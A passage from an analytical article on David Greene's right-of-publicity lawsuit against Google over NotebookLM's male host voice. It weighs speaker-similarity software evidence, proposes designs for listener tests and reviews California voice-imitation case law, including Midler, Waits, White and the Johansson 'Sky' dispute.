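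Three of the four modern clones therefore matched the person they imitated, and two of them scored well within the range of genuine recordings. One scored 32.7 even though its average pitch was about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the real recording. If Google had cloned Greene, scores like the firm's would be unsurprising. But a low score for Greene wouldn't have cleared Google, because one clone scored only 0.002, a ratio of 500 to 1 against a match with the person it copied.

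The experiment covers only four speakers and one examiner's casework, so it can't show how common such results are. Every clone imitated the person whose genuine recording the examiner had for comparison. Google's explanation is that it built a synthetic voice from one man's voice and that the result happens to resemble another's. The most relevant comparison would therefore be how often synthetic voices match people who had nothing to do with them, which the experiment didn't test.

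Some synthetic voices may be easier than others to mistake for another person's. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), researchers cloned the voices of people with impaired speech and mapped the clones' TitaNet embeddings. Most speakers' clones formed separate clusters, but one man's spread out near the middle of the map, closer to other speakers and easier to confuse with them. Impaired speech is very different from a podcast host's, so this result is only a reason to check where the male host voice falls on such a map.

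### From a similar voice to training

Even a perfect match would not prove the firm's conclusion that Google trained its model on Greene's voice, because the software has no access to Google's training data and can't detect how a voice was created. The firm's chief executive cited experience with voice-recognition models, but judging whether two voices match is a different skill from working out what a speech model was trained on.

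AudioLM and SoundStorm could already copy voices that were not in their training data, and such cloning is now common. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes a form of cloning that needs only one sample of the speaker's voice. Malinka and colleagues also cloned voices without extra training for each person.

Greene's lawyers presented the scores, their best measurement of similarity, as a "confidence rating" that Google trained on his voice, but the scores can't show that. This may hurt his case less than it seems to. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated copying as merely a means to the alleged misappropriation. If the state court does the same, Greene won't need the software to prove training.

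### What a sound test would look like

Anyone could repeat the firm's test and improve on it. The complaint refers to the company's "proprietary scale", but cosine similarity is a standard formula. WeSpeaker, SpeechBrain and TitaNet are publicly available, and Greene's broadcasts are easy to find.

A better test would first measure how closely Greene's own recordings match one another. The firm reported no score between two genuine recordings of him, so the male host voice's score of 0.60 is hard to interpret. If his "Morning Edition" recordings typically scored 0.62 against his recent podcasts, 0.60 for the host would be remarkable. If they scored 0.85, the host would look more like somebody who resembles him. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) includes this kind of baseline. It compares 21 synthetic sentences with 15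 real recordings of the target speaker, and also measures how close the speaker's real recordings are to one another.

All the audio would need the same preparation. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) trimmed silences and gave every clip the same peak volume and sampling rate. It scored each clip with three recognition models, comparing it with both a single real clip and the average of four. For an Audio Overview, the tester would also have to cut out the female host, including the moments when both hosts talk at once.

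Those researchers also gave every speaker different sentences, so that shared wording couldn't make two voices seem more alike. By contrast, Greene's lawyers later prepared audio exhibits in which each pair of recordings covers the same subject. They uploaded two excerpts from his 2025 podcasts to NotebookLM and filed the resulting Audio Overviews beside the originals. The complaint gives no scores for these recordings, so the firm's figures apply only to the voice as it was when the firm tested it, probably in 2024. Google has updated NotebookLM since.

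The most important improvement would be a much larger comparison group, perhaps several hundred American men who talk conversationally on the radio or in podcasts, including Laporte and Shepard. Someone from neither side should choose them and replace their names with numbers, so that the analyst doesn't know which one is Greene. The analyst should also set the threshold before seeing any scores. Chance resemblance would become much less plausible if Greene came first by a wide margin, but his 0.60 would mean very little if thirty other men scored higher.

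Researchers would also need synthetic voices of known origin to calculate a likelihood ratio for the result. They could build some from recordings of particular men and others from recordings of actors who sound like those men, then see how often each kind produces a score like Greene's. Malinka and colleagues recommend that examiners use a deepfake detector's scores only after the detector has been validated and calibrated for conditions like those of the case. The same standard would be reasonable for a claim that a company built a synthetic voice from a particular person's voice.

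The test should also include the actor's session recordings. If Greene matched the male host voice better than the actor did, Google would have to explain how a voice based on the actor came out closer to Greene's.

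## A person's voice and a public-radio style

People who say the male host voice sounds like David Greene may mean different things. They could mean its physical sound, such as its pitch and its timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people speaking at the same pitch. They could mean Greene's personal manner, such as his rhythm, the words he stresses and his "uhhs" and "likes". Or they could mean that the host talks like a public-radio presenter, a style Greene shares with many of his colleagues.

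Yang and colleagues draw on the phonetician Francis Nolan's account, in which the vocal tract sets physical limits on a voice and the speaker makes choices within them. Timbre depends heavily on anatomy, while manner of speaking is more a matter of choice and habit, so other people can learn it. Greene, for example, learned from Don Gonyea to sound conversational. An actor could probably pick up Greene's pauses more easily than his timbre.

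Greene's complaint relies on both sound and manner. He alleges that the host has "the same sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms" as he does. He also objects to the copying of his "personality" and his "show formats". This is the weakest part of his case, since many podcasts consist of two people chatting about the news.

When NPR's Leila Fadel asked why the voice sounded like him, Greene pointed largely to the manner of speaking. "It's not just the voice," he said, according to the transcript in NHPR's *Former 'Morning Edition' host accuses Google of stealing his voice* (2026). He mentioned little phrases and ways of emphasising words and putting a question together. But a language model writes the script for Audio Overviews, so the wording of a question comes from the model, not from whoever supplied the sound of the voice.

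The female host also seems to share much of this manner. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, studied Audio Overviews made from a range of documents, including twenty made from a blank page. The two hosts switched fairly randomly between explaining and asking questions, and overall each spoke for almost exactly as long as the other. The transcription service Otter.ai, which is usually good at separating human speakers, failed to separate them, and Rettberg wondered whether they differed only in pitch. This is one observation with one piece of software, but if it is right, manner alone can't explain why people hear Greene in the male host and not in the female one.

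### Who heard Greene and who heard somebody else

The most useful witnesses are people who thought of Greene before anyone suggested him. Mike Pesca, who hosts the podcast "The Gist" and used to work with Greene at NPR, identifies actors in television commercials by ear as a hobby. He told the Post he thought "That's David Greene" the first time he heard NotebookLM, according to the story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He assumed at first that Google had trained the tool on Greene's voice and paid him. That assumption matters as much as the recognition, because Greene says the voice falsely associates him with the product. However, Pesca was recalling his first impression after Greene had sued.

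The Poynter article predates the lawsuit. Greene's lawyers attribute it to a Samuel Stewart and date it 7 October 2024, but Poynter (2024) published it on 9 December under the name of Jerome Socolovsky, NPR's audio journalism trainer. The complaint calls its source "one media observer", which understates his expertise. Socolovsky teaches people to do the work Greene did and wrote a book based on more than 80 interviews with NPR staff. He named Greene with little hedging and went on to call the host "the fake David Greene".

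Greene also cites messages that journalists and users sent him, and Exhibit 1 to his complaint collects social-media posts comparing the male host voice to his. This evidence shows that he and his friends did not imagine the likeness, but not how common that reaction was. A colleague who heard the podcast and wasn't reminded of anyone had no reason to write to Greene, and the exhibit includes only posts that make the comparison.

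Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *VoiceMorph* that a recording of one's own voice sounds wrong because people normally hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull. Greene has spent years listening to recordings of himself and told Fadel that he picks them apart. He probably knows his recorded voice better than most people know theirs, but he first listened to the male host after others had told him about the likeness.

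In his complaint, Greene claims that many reviewers compared the host to him, and he quotes two reviews. Only the Poynter article names him. The other, from the travel-industry site Web in Travel, describes the podcast as having "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", with "uhms" and "aahs". The complaint dates this review 10 January 2024, eight months before Audio Overviews existed, so somebody may have misread 1 October. The passage describes a style of programme and doesn't mention Greene, which makes it odd evidence for his lawyers to have chosen and, if anything, helps Google.

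Other listeners also heard a general broadcasting style. Rettberg describes both hosts as "generic American podcast or radio voices". In *Whose Voice?*, Mishra (2025) complains of a "certain Midwestern TV-news blandness". Ed Baig, who answers technology questions for AARP, an organisation for older Americans, wrote that bystanders who weren't paying close attention might mistake the audio for a public radio show. None of them mentioned Greene, but they weren't trying to identify a presenter and might have recognised him if asked.

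Some listeners named other broadcasters. Besides Leo Laporte and the hosts of "Armchair Expert", commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, named Chris Fisher of the podcast network Jupiter Broadcasting. One commenter, who had listened to Fisher for twenty years, said the imitation had fooled him, but he was describing a third voice that interrupted a podcast after the two usual hosts had spoken. Android Authority (2025) reported that users were hearing a mysterious third male voice in longer Audio Overviews. The Fisher comparison may therefore not apply to the default male host.

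The names people suggest seem to depend on what they listen to. Pesca and Socolovsky, who know NPR from the inside, thought of an NPR presenter, while a user of a technology forum thought of a technology podcaster. We would expect this if the male host sounded like a generic presenter and each listener matched him to the closest familiar example. We would expect much the same if he sounded like Greene in particular, because only people who know Greene's voice could name him. People who know both Greene's and Laporte's voices well could help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has asked them systematically.

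### The archetypal presenter

Adam Eisgrau, who directs AI and copyright policy at the Chamber of Progress, thinks a jury could decide that it is hearing a type of presenter rather than Greene. The Chamber is a self-described centre-left coalition that lobbies on technology policy. It represents the technology industry's interests, although it says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it doesn't speak for individual companies, according to The National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*.

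Eisgrau told the Post that Greene may win if a jury finds that the voice is "fully Mr. Greene's". He may not win if jurors find that it only shares some attributes with his and is "fundamentally an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" that the system learned from a large data set.

This argument is serious because a similarity that many speakers share is weak evidence. Greene has a warm baritone and says "uhh", but so do many other men in radio. One Hacker News commenter, who claimed to have worked as a sound engineer for thirty years, argued that stations have long selected for average voices because audiences complain about annoying ones. If so, a system that learned from a lot of broadcasting would tend to sound like many broadcasters at once.

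Eisgrau's explanation and Google's could both be true, because an actor could have supplied the sound and the training data some of the delivery. But his two outcomes don't include a voice that is only partly Greene's but that many people would still take for his. James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told the Post that the voices don't have to be 100% identical for Greene to have a case. Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his to affect his reputation or his opportunities to make money from his voice.

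The best reply to Eisgrau is that people can recognise an individual within a genre. Regular NPR listeners can tell its presenters apart even though most of them sound relaxed and friendly. Socolovsky presumably knows the house style as well as anyone, and he could have said that he heard only that style, as the Web in Travel reviewer did. Instead he named one man and called the other voice "indeterminate". The software scores also support this, because the male host scored higher with Greene than with four other men at NPR. The evidence comes from only a handful of listeners and a very small comparison group, but it makes a purely generic voice less likely.

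### How well people match voices

Experiments give some idea of how often people mistake one speaker for another. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. For each judgment, a listener heard two recordings, typically about twelve seconds each, and said whether they came from the same person. When the speakers were different, both came from the same group of five, matched by gender, age bracket and broad accent or dialect group.

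Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran a similar test in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of more than 200 speakers with ElevenLabs, according to the paper's 2024 preprint.

| What listeners compared | Answered "same person": Tang and Groh (average) | Answered "same person": Barrington and colleagues (median listener) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 69% | 100% |
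| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% | 83.3% |
| Two different but similar speakers | 26% | 11.1% |

The two sets of numbers may be far apart partly because of the choice of recordings. When Tang and Groh took both clips from one recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time, compared with 69% when the clips came from different recordings. But in both experiments, listeners accepted clones somewhat less often than real recordings and much more often than a different person.

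A test like Tang and Groh's could compare Greene with the male host. If about a quarter of answers were "same", the host would sound no more like Greene than two men of similar age and accent usually sound like each other. If close to 60% were "same", the host would sound about as much like Greene as a deliberate clone typically sounds like its source.

Even if most listeners thought Greene and the NotebookLM voice were the same person, that would not prove that Google cloned him. In 11% of Tang and Groh's pairs of different speakers, most listeners thought they were hearing one person. An actor who had never heard of Greene could therefore sound enough like him to fool most listeners. If most listeners heard two different people, that wouldn't clear Google either, because most listeners in the study judged 26% of the clones to be a different person from the original speaker.

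Most of these listeners were judging strangers. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't pick the first speaker's name from a list of four. They note that earlier research found people tend to hear two recordings of one speaker as two people, but less so when they know the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also tested unfamiliar voices, cautions that a clone that convinces strangers may not convince people who know the original well. Greene's friends and former colleagues should be harder to fool than the public, so their reactions deserve some weight despite the way they came to light.

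Listeners who recognise a voice don't necessarily associate the speaker's reputation with whatever the voice is saying. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised or commented on a familiar person's cloned voice when a designed character spoke with it. The evidence that they attributed that person's traits to the character was much weaker. Greene alleges that NotebookLM benefits from the goodwill attached to him, and to prove this he would have to show more than that people recognise him.

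Listeners also notice things that software misses. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), people rated voice clones as less like the original speaker when that speaker had an accent. Several software models also rated the accented clones as less similar, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for variation among each speaker's own recordings. The researchers suggest that cloning altered accent patterns that people use to recognise a speaker. Listeners might likewise rate a host with Greene's speech habits but a different timbre as more like him than software would.

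### Side-by-side clips

Most people who have compared the two voices probably did so in a news story. PC Gamer's *A radio host is suing Google for an AI-generated voice*, for example, placed a clip of Greene discussing Donald Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" next to NotebookLM's version. Greene's lawyer Joshua Michelangelo Stein has encouraged people to listen to the recordings and judge for themselves.

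This is a poor way to measure recognition. The headline has already told people whose voice to listen for, and they hear only two voices, so they can't tell whether another presenter would sound just as much like the NotebookLM host. The clips also favour Greene because the NotebookLM podcast summarises an excerpt from his own programme, and the host may reuse some of his phrases.

The Hacker News discussion shows how unreliable the results can be. After hearing various clips, some commenters thought the host's voice was clearly higher than Greene's, while one noticed that both pronounced a final "s" the same way. Another, who had listened to Greene on NPR for years and did hear a similarity, objected that the sample of Greene came from an interview in which he was the guest, and that broadcasters speak differently when presenting.

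A jury would also know who was suing whom before it heard the recordings. Side-by-side listening is hard to avoid in court, and it can at least expose an absurd claim. But jurors would benefit from knowing how listeners reacted when nobody had told them what to expect.

### A fair listener test

The researchers would first need several clips of the male host speaking alone, from Audio Overviews on subjects unrelated to Greene's programmes. They should note when Google's system generated each clip and check that the occasional third voice isn't in it. Greene's clips should come from programmes he was presenting, preferably from around the time Audio Overviews launched, because voices change with age.

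The test should begin by asking, "Do you recognise this speaker, and if so, who is it?" Nobody should mention Greene, Google or the lawsuit beforehand. At the end, the researchers should ask whether participants had heard about the case or used NotebookLM, and should analyse the responses of those who had separately. Press coverage since February 2026 has made it harder to find listeners who don't know about the case.

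Other participants should hear a less familiar male presenter with a similar public-radio style. If 30% of Greene's regular listeners named him when they heard the male host, but only 5% did when they heard the other presenter, the 25-point difference would be good evidence that something about the host's voice makes them think of Greene. If 25% named him when they heard the other presenter, most of the effect would come from the genre, and Eisgrau would be largely right.

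The researchers should recruit people who know Greene's voice and people who don't, and report the results separately, because only the first group can name him. They would also need a random sample to estimate how much of the public would recognise him, since a test of devoted NPR listeners could make him look more famous than he is. This matters because California law requires the plaintiff's voice to be distinctive and widely known.

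People who don't know Greene can still take part in a line-up. They would hear the male host and then six real men, including Greene, Laporte, Dax Shepard and the actor Google hired, and choose the closest match or "none of these". The other two should be presenters of similar age and accent, and someone from neither side should choose them, as in the software test. If listeners all picked one of the six at random, Greene would get about 17% of the choices. If they consistently chose the actor, that would support Google's account of where the voice came from.

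A final round could test whether the host reminds listeners of Greene because of the sound of the voice or its delivery. The researchers could use voice-conversion software to give the host's lines another presenter's timbre while keeping much of the original timing and intonation, then play them to people who know Greene. If these listeners still named him, they would be responding mainly to the delivery. If they no longer did, the likeness would lie mostly in the sound of the voice, which is harder to explain as a shared public-radio style.

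## When imitating a voice is unlawful in California

To win, Greene must show that Google took something that belongs to him, not just that the voice closely resembles his, because California has no law against sounding like somebody else. His two main claims differ in what they cover. Section 3344 covers the knowing use of his own voice. The common-law right of publicity, as federal judges have interpreted it, also stops a company from deliberately imitating a well-known voice to sell a product.

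Those judges worked out the rule in three lawsuits over advertisements, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided between 1988 and 1992. The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from federal courts in California and other western states. Greene's case is now back before a state judge, who may find the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

### Bette Midler and the Ford commercials

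In 1985 Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials with popular songs of the 1970s, hoping to remind young professionals of their college days. The agency wanted the original singers but couldn't get them for ten of the songs, so it hired soundalikes.

One of the ten songs was "Do You Want To Dance", which Bette Midler had recorded in 1973. Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, recounts that the agency phoned her manager, who asked whether it was about a commercial and, when told it was, said they were not interested. The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played her the record and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record", leaving out a few "aahs". Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler, as did a personal manager in the entertainment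 business who had no connection with Midler.

Ford had a licence for the song and never used Midler's name or picture. The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief", but found no legal principle against imitating a voice and ruled for them without a trial.

On appeal, Midler lost under section 3344 but won under the common law. The statute protects a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness", and Noonan read "voice" as the person's actual voice. "The voice they used was Hedwig's, not hers," he wrote. He added that a likeness is a visual image, not a vocal imitation. But section 3344 leaves other legal remedies in place, and he thought the common law went further. The Ninth Circuit had already allowed a racing driver to sue over a cigarette commercial that showed his distinctive car but not his face, and Noonan considered a voice more personal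 than a car.

Noonan held only that sellers commit a wrong when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He declined to say that every imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. The ruling gave Midler only the right to a trial.

Google could argue that a rule about singers doesn't cover Greene, who is a broadcaster. That would be an odd place to draw the line, because Noonan's reasoning begins with ordinary speech. He observed that we recognise a friend on the phone from a few words, and he thought this even truer of singing.

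### Tom Waits and the corn chips

Three years after the Ford campaign, the agency Tracy-Locke needed a radio commercial for a new flavour of Frito-Lay's Doritos. It modelled the commercial on "Step Right Up", a 1976 Tom Waits song that makes fun of advertising. Waits has a famously gravelly voice and refused on principle to do commercials.

According to Judge Boochever's 1992 opinion in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, Frito-Lay's advertising agency first tried a singer with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives at both companies disliked the result. The agency then auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting his Waits imitation. The creative team was surprised by how much he sounded like Waits. The musical director warned Carter that he probably wouldn't get the job, because the resemblance could cause legal problems.

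Carter got the job. At the recording session, the executive producer grew worried and tried to get him to "back off" the imitation, but neither the client nor the creative team liked that version. The producer also recorded another singer as a precaution. On the day the commercial was due out, a Tracy-Locke executive spoke by phone for ten minutes with the agency's lawyer, who described the risk of a lawsuit as "high profile" but thought Waits would lose because the law doesn't protect a musical style. Frito-Lay heard both versions, learned of the risk and chose Carter's. A jury found for Waits, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its verdict on the imitation of his voice.

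Carter already imitated Waits, so nobody had to order him to, and the agency even asked him to tone it down. This helps Greene, because he may not need a memo telling an actor to sound like him. Proof that Google picked the actor because he sounded like Greene might be enough.

The appeal also depended on the difference between a voice and a style. Frito-Lay admitted copying Waits's style, and both sides agreed that this alone was lawful. The trial judge told the jury that it could find for Waits only if listeners who knew his voice believed he was performing. It wasn't enough that the singer reminded them of him or sounded like him. Boochever relied on this instruction to conclude that the jury had not confused voice with style.

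It is less clear whether cadence counts as voice or style. *The Implications of Waits v. Frito-Lay for Advertisers Who Use Celebrity Sound-Alikes* (Buckley, 1994) quotes Waits complaining that the imitator had copied "the way I wait before I start a phrase" as well as "the hair on my voice". Google can call the host's likeness to Greene a matter of style if most of it lies in a relaxed public-radio delivery, but that argument is much weaker if it lies in timbre.

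The instruction about belief is awkward to apply to a synthetic host. Google tells users that the hosts are AI, so a listener who understands the product won't think that Greene himself recorded a discussion of their lecture notes. But they might think, as Mike Pesca did, that Google had licensed his voice. Greene covers this possibility by alleging that listeners believed the host to be him "or associated with him". In Waits's case, the jury had to find more than a belief in such an association.

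### Vanna White and the robot

The case that stretches "identity" furthest, brought by the "Wheel of Fortune" hostess Vanna White, did not involve a voice. Samsung ran a magazine advertisement for video recorders that showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside the programme's letter board. The joke was that the programme would still be running in 2012, with a robot as its hostess. Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad, but White had not agreed to it and was not paid.

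In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Goodwin agreed with the trial court that the robot in Samsung's ad was not White's "likeness" under section 3344. But he let her common-law claim go forward because he thought it didn't matter how a company takes someone's identity. If the law banned only nine specific methods, he reasoned, a clever advertiser would find a tenth. He pointed out that although long gowns and blonde wigs are common, only White wore them while turning letters on the *Wheel of Fortune* set.

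This helps Greene. Google can't escape the common-law claim simply because software produced the voice, and an imitation can support the claim even when nobody mistakes it for the real person, as nobody mistook the robot for White.

But the advertisement supplied a great deal of context. An Audio Overview has no "Morning Edition" logo or any other sign of Greene, so listeners would have to identify him by voice alone. Judge Arthur Alarcon dissented from the decision on the common-law claim, writing that he could find no California court that had protected "identity" beyond a name or likeness. Google could raise the same objection before a state judge, who is freer than a federal trial judge to accept it.

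### The elements side by side

Goodwin quotes a state appeals court as saying that a plaintiff may plead a common law claim by alleging that the defendant used his identity, took his name or likeness for its own advantage without his consent, and injured him. Midler's case adds requirements when the defendant imitated a voice. California's *Civil Code section 3344* is worded differently.

| Element | Section 3344 | Common-law right of publicity |
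|---|---|---|
| What the defendant took | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness; in Midler's case, "voice" meant the actual voice | Identity, which can include an imitated voice |
| Distinctive and widely known voice | Not in the text | Required for an imitation |
| Kind of use | In products or goods, or to advertise or sell goods or services | For the defendant's advantage; for an imitation, to sell a product |
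| Consent | None given beforehand | None |
| State of mind | Knowing use | For an imitation, deliberate |
| Harm | Injury from the use | Injury from the use |

An unknown person can sue under section 3344 if a company puts a recording of their voice in an advertisement. A soundalike case needs a plaintiff with a well-known voice and a defendant who meant to copy it.

### Whose voice is it?

If Google built the male host voice only from an actor's recordings, Greene's first claim would probably fail. The voice used would be the actor's, just as the voice in Midler's case was Hedwig's, and Greene, like Midler, could rely only on the common law. That would be true even if Google had told the actor to sound like Greene.

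Greene could ask the state court to read the statute more broadly. It covers use "in any manner", and it defines "photograph" but not "voice". However, the Ninth Circuit repeated its narrow reading in White's case, and even Alarcon agreed that the robot was not her likeness. The Legislature also revised California's separate statute for dead people in 2025 to deal with digital replicas, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap, a reference site on these laws. Section 3344, which protects the living, still doesn't mention them. Google can argue that lawmakers knew how to cover computer-made imitations and left them out of section 3344.

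The October ruling that Coats reported doesn't resolve the question, because the judge had to take as true Greene's allegation that Google trained the voice on his recordings.

If Greene is right about that, and Google's engineers fine-tuned the model on "Morning Edition" or used a clip of him as a hidden voice prompt, Noonan's reason for rejecting Midler's statutory claim would not apply. He rejected it because the voice belonged to another person, Hedwig, and here there would be no other person. Google would probably answer that Greene never spoke the words and that its software generates new sound that merely resembles him.

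Goodwin's opinion contains a small hint in Greene's favour. He contrasted Samsung's robot with a "manikin molded to White's precise features" and left open when a resemblance might become a likeness. A synthetic voice fitted to recordings of Greene is more like the manikin than the robot. The passage concerned only visual likeness, so Greene would be asking for a new ruling on voices, though a reasonable one.

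The argument is much weaker if his broadcasts were only a tiny part of the pretraining data. Section 3344 concerns the use of a voice on or in a product, or to sell one. If nothing recognisable of Greene comes out of the model, it is hard to say that his voice is in the product, even though Google would, in everyday English, have "used his voice" to build the model.

Greene also has a tactical reason not to rest the claim on training alone, because he won the remand on the basis that his claims concern NotebookLM's output. In the order, which Loeb & Loeb quote, Judge Breyer described them as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". The comparison is very favorable to Greene's common-law claim but unfavorable to his statutory claim, because Midler lost hers.

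### Is the voice distinctive and widely known?

A voice need not be as odd as Waits's growl to be legally distinctive. The trial judge in Waits's case told jurors that a voice is distinctive if listeners can tell it from other singers' voices and if its particular qualities identify the singer. Frito-Lay's experts argued that recognition depends on what a listener expects to hear, and that a similar style makes recognition easier. Boochever refused to treat distinctiveness and recognisability as separate legal ideas.

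A pleasant baritone can therefore qualify if people know whose it is. Pesca and Jerome Socolovsky are good witnesses for Greene on this point because both thought of him without prompting. Google can point to listeners who thought of Leo Laporte or of nobody. Frito-Lay's argument failed as a point of law, but Google's experts could still use it as a factual one. They could argue that people who knew Greene's work at NPR may have expected an NPR voice as soon as they heard two friendly hosts explaining the news.

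Fame may be easier to prove. Frito-Lay argued that Waits, a "prestige artist" rather than a superstar, had to be as well known as Midler. The Ninth Circuit rejected this, and Buckley quotes its explanation that "well known" is a relative term. He approves of the result but complains that the court gave little guidance for later cases.

Greene's NPR audience compares well with a cult singer's. But he had been off "Morning Edition" for more than three years when Audio Overviews appeared, and a jury might think people know the programme better than his voice. In his complaint, *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), Greene tries to show that he still has a public presence. He says, for instance, that his new sports programme reached 99 radio stations in four months.

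### Use in a product, without consent

Midler, Waits and White all sued over advertisements in which an imitation promoted a separate product, such as Doritos. In NotebookLM, the disputed voice is part of the product itself, which may make commercial use easier to prove.

Section 3344 covers the use of a voice "on or in" "products, merchandise, or goods", but it mentions "services" only in the part about advertising and selling. If a court regarded NotebookLM as a service, Greene would have to show that Google used his voice to advertise or sell it. His own lawyers call it both a product and a service. I doubt this would defeat him, since he alleges both kinds of use. He says Google made the voice a "default selling feature" and used it in demonstrations, promotional blog posts, videos and the Spotify partnership. He also points out that paying subscribers get NotebookLM as part of a package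 costing $19.99 a month.

The common-law version raises a similar issue, because Noonan described imitation "in order to sell a product". Google could object that it wanted a host who was easy to listen to, not one who could sell a product. That objection looks weak, because a company that sells a podcast generator on the quality of its hosts is using their voices to sell it.

Consent is the simplest element. Greene alleges that Google never approached him, and Google's public defence has been that the voice comes from someone else, not that he agreed to its use. Even a licence to use NPR's recordings would probably not settle the matter, because Ford had permission to use the song and still faced a trial over the voice.

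Greene must also show injury. He makes podcasts for a living and alleges that NotebookLM's podcasts compete with his and make his voice harder to license. Midler, by contrast, did no television commercials, so in Noonan's view she was not competing with the advertisers.

### What Google knew and intended

In each of the three advertising cases, the plaintiff could show that the defendants had a particular person in mind. Young & Rubicam called Midler's manager and told Hedwig to sound like Midler. Tracy-Locke's staff discussed Waits by name, and Samsung's team named its advertisement after White.

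Greene has no comparable evidence yet. The complaint alleges that Google knew how recognisable his voice was and intended to confuse people, but it doesn't identify an employee who mentioned him. It doesn't allege that Google told an actor to imitate him, or even mention a hired actor. His main argument is an inference that, given his long career, the resemblance "cannot be coincidental or accidental".

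That overstates what a resemblance can prove, since Tang and Groh's experiment showed that unrelated speakers sometimes sound alike. The likeness is a good reason to ask Google for its casting records, but it could have an innocent explanation. Greene also argues that a company as large as Google must be familiar with his rights. This argument is weaker still, because Google could know that people have rights in their voices without knowing whose voice is in the product.

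None of this is unusual this early in a case, when the defendant has the records. In their podcast *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026), two lawyers at the firm Weintraub Tobin also identified training data and "knowing use" as key issues.

Google could also have gained this knowledge later. Socolovsky's article was online from December 2024, and Google knew of the comparison no later than February 2026, when Greene served his complaint. If the voice is Greene's, Google would find it hard to argue that it kept using it unknowingly after that. But if the voice is the actor's, learning that it sounds like Greene would not make it Greene's voice.

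The common law covers deliberate imitation, so Google's intent when it created the voice matters most. Google may have created the voice a second time, in 2025. If its engineers rebuilt the host on Gemini that year, someone decided to keep a voice that Socolovsky had already publicly linked to Greene. Messages from that period could show whether anyone at Google had noticed the link. But a decision to keep a popular host would not by itself show that Google wanted to sound like Greene.

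### Scarlett Johansson and "Sky"

A 2024 dispute between the actor Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, shows that intent can be hard to judge even with more evidence than Greene has. Johansson had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film "Her". She said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her in September 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. According to her statement, he contacted her agent again in May 2024, but OpenAI demonstrated a new version two days later, before they could speak.

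The voice in the demonstration, "Sky", reminded many people of Johansson. Altman posted the single word "her" that day. Johansson's lawyers asked how OpenAI had made the voice, and the company withdrew it.

Johansson's case looks a lot like Midler's in that OpenAI asked for her voice, she refused, and a similar voice appeared in its product. But OpenAI said that another professional actress had voiced Sky in her natural voice, and Altman said that the company had cast her before contacting Johansson and never intended a resemblance.

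Reporting by the Washington Post largely supported this. Nitasha Tiku used documents, recordings and interviews to establish that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman approached Johansson. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film "Her". The Post also heard brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

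The timing is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't hire the actress as a substitute after Johansson refused. Someone at the company may still have had the film in mind from the start, and Altman's post would give a jury some reason to suspect this. No court had to decide the question, because OpenAI withdrew the voice and Johansson did not sue at the time.

The dispute also raises the question of whether anyone has "deliberately imitated" a celebrity when a company hires a person because their natural voice resembles the celebrity's. The older cases leave this open because Hedwig and Carter were both doing impressions. Arguably the company has, since Noonan's rule is about what the sellers do, and they would have chosen the voice for its likeness. But performers also have a fair interest in earning a living with their natural voices. A court would probably look for further evidence that the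 company was seeking the celebrity's identity, such as a casting brief that named her.

Greene's case lacks the most suspicious parts of Johansson's. He does not allege that Google asked to use his voice and he refused, and he cites no hint from a Google executive that the voice was meant to be his. The case also lacks the evidence that helped OpenAI, because Google has not said when it hired its actor or what it asked him to do, and has not let reporters hear his natural voice. If Google's account is true, an early audition tape could help it as much as the actress's voice test helped OpenAI.

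### How the claims fare under each explanation

The result for each claim depends on how Google made the voice. The table assumes that Greene can prove his voice is distinctive and widely known.

| What happened | Section 3344 | Common-law right |
|---|---|---|
| Google used Greene's recordings to shape the male host voice | His best chance, if a synthetic copy counts as his "voice" | Strong, if Google meant to copy him |
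| Greene's recordings were only in the pretraining data | Weak | Weak, without deliberate imitation |
| Google chose an actor because he sounded like Greene, or directed him to | Probably fails, as Midler's claim did | Strong, and closest to Waits's case |
| Google hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene | Fails | Probably fails |

Even using Greene's recordings might not violate the statute if the engineers took an unlabelled clip and did not know who was speaking. Greene would then have difficulty proving that they knowingly used his voice or deliberately imitated it.

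### News, public affairs and free expression

Even a proven use of someone's voice can be lawful. Section 3344 exempts uses "in connection with any news, public affairs, or sports broadcast or account". Without this exemption, a radio station would need a senator's consent to play a clip of a speech.

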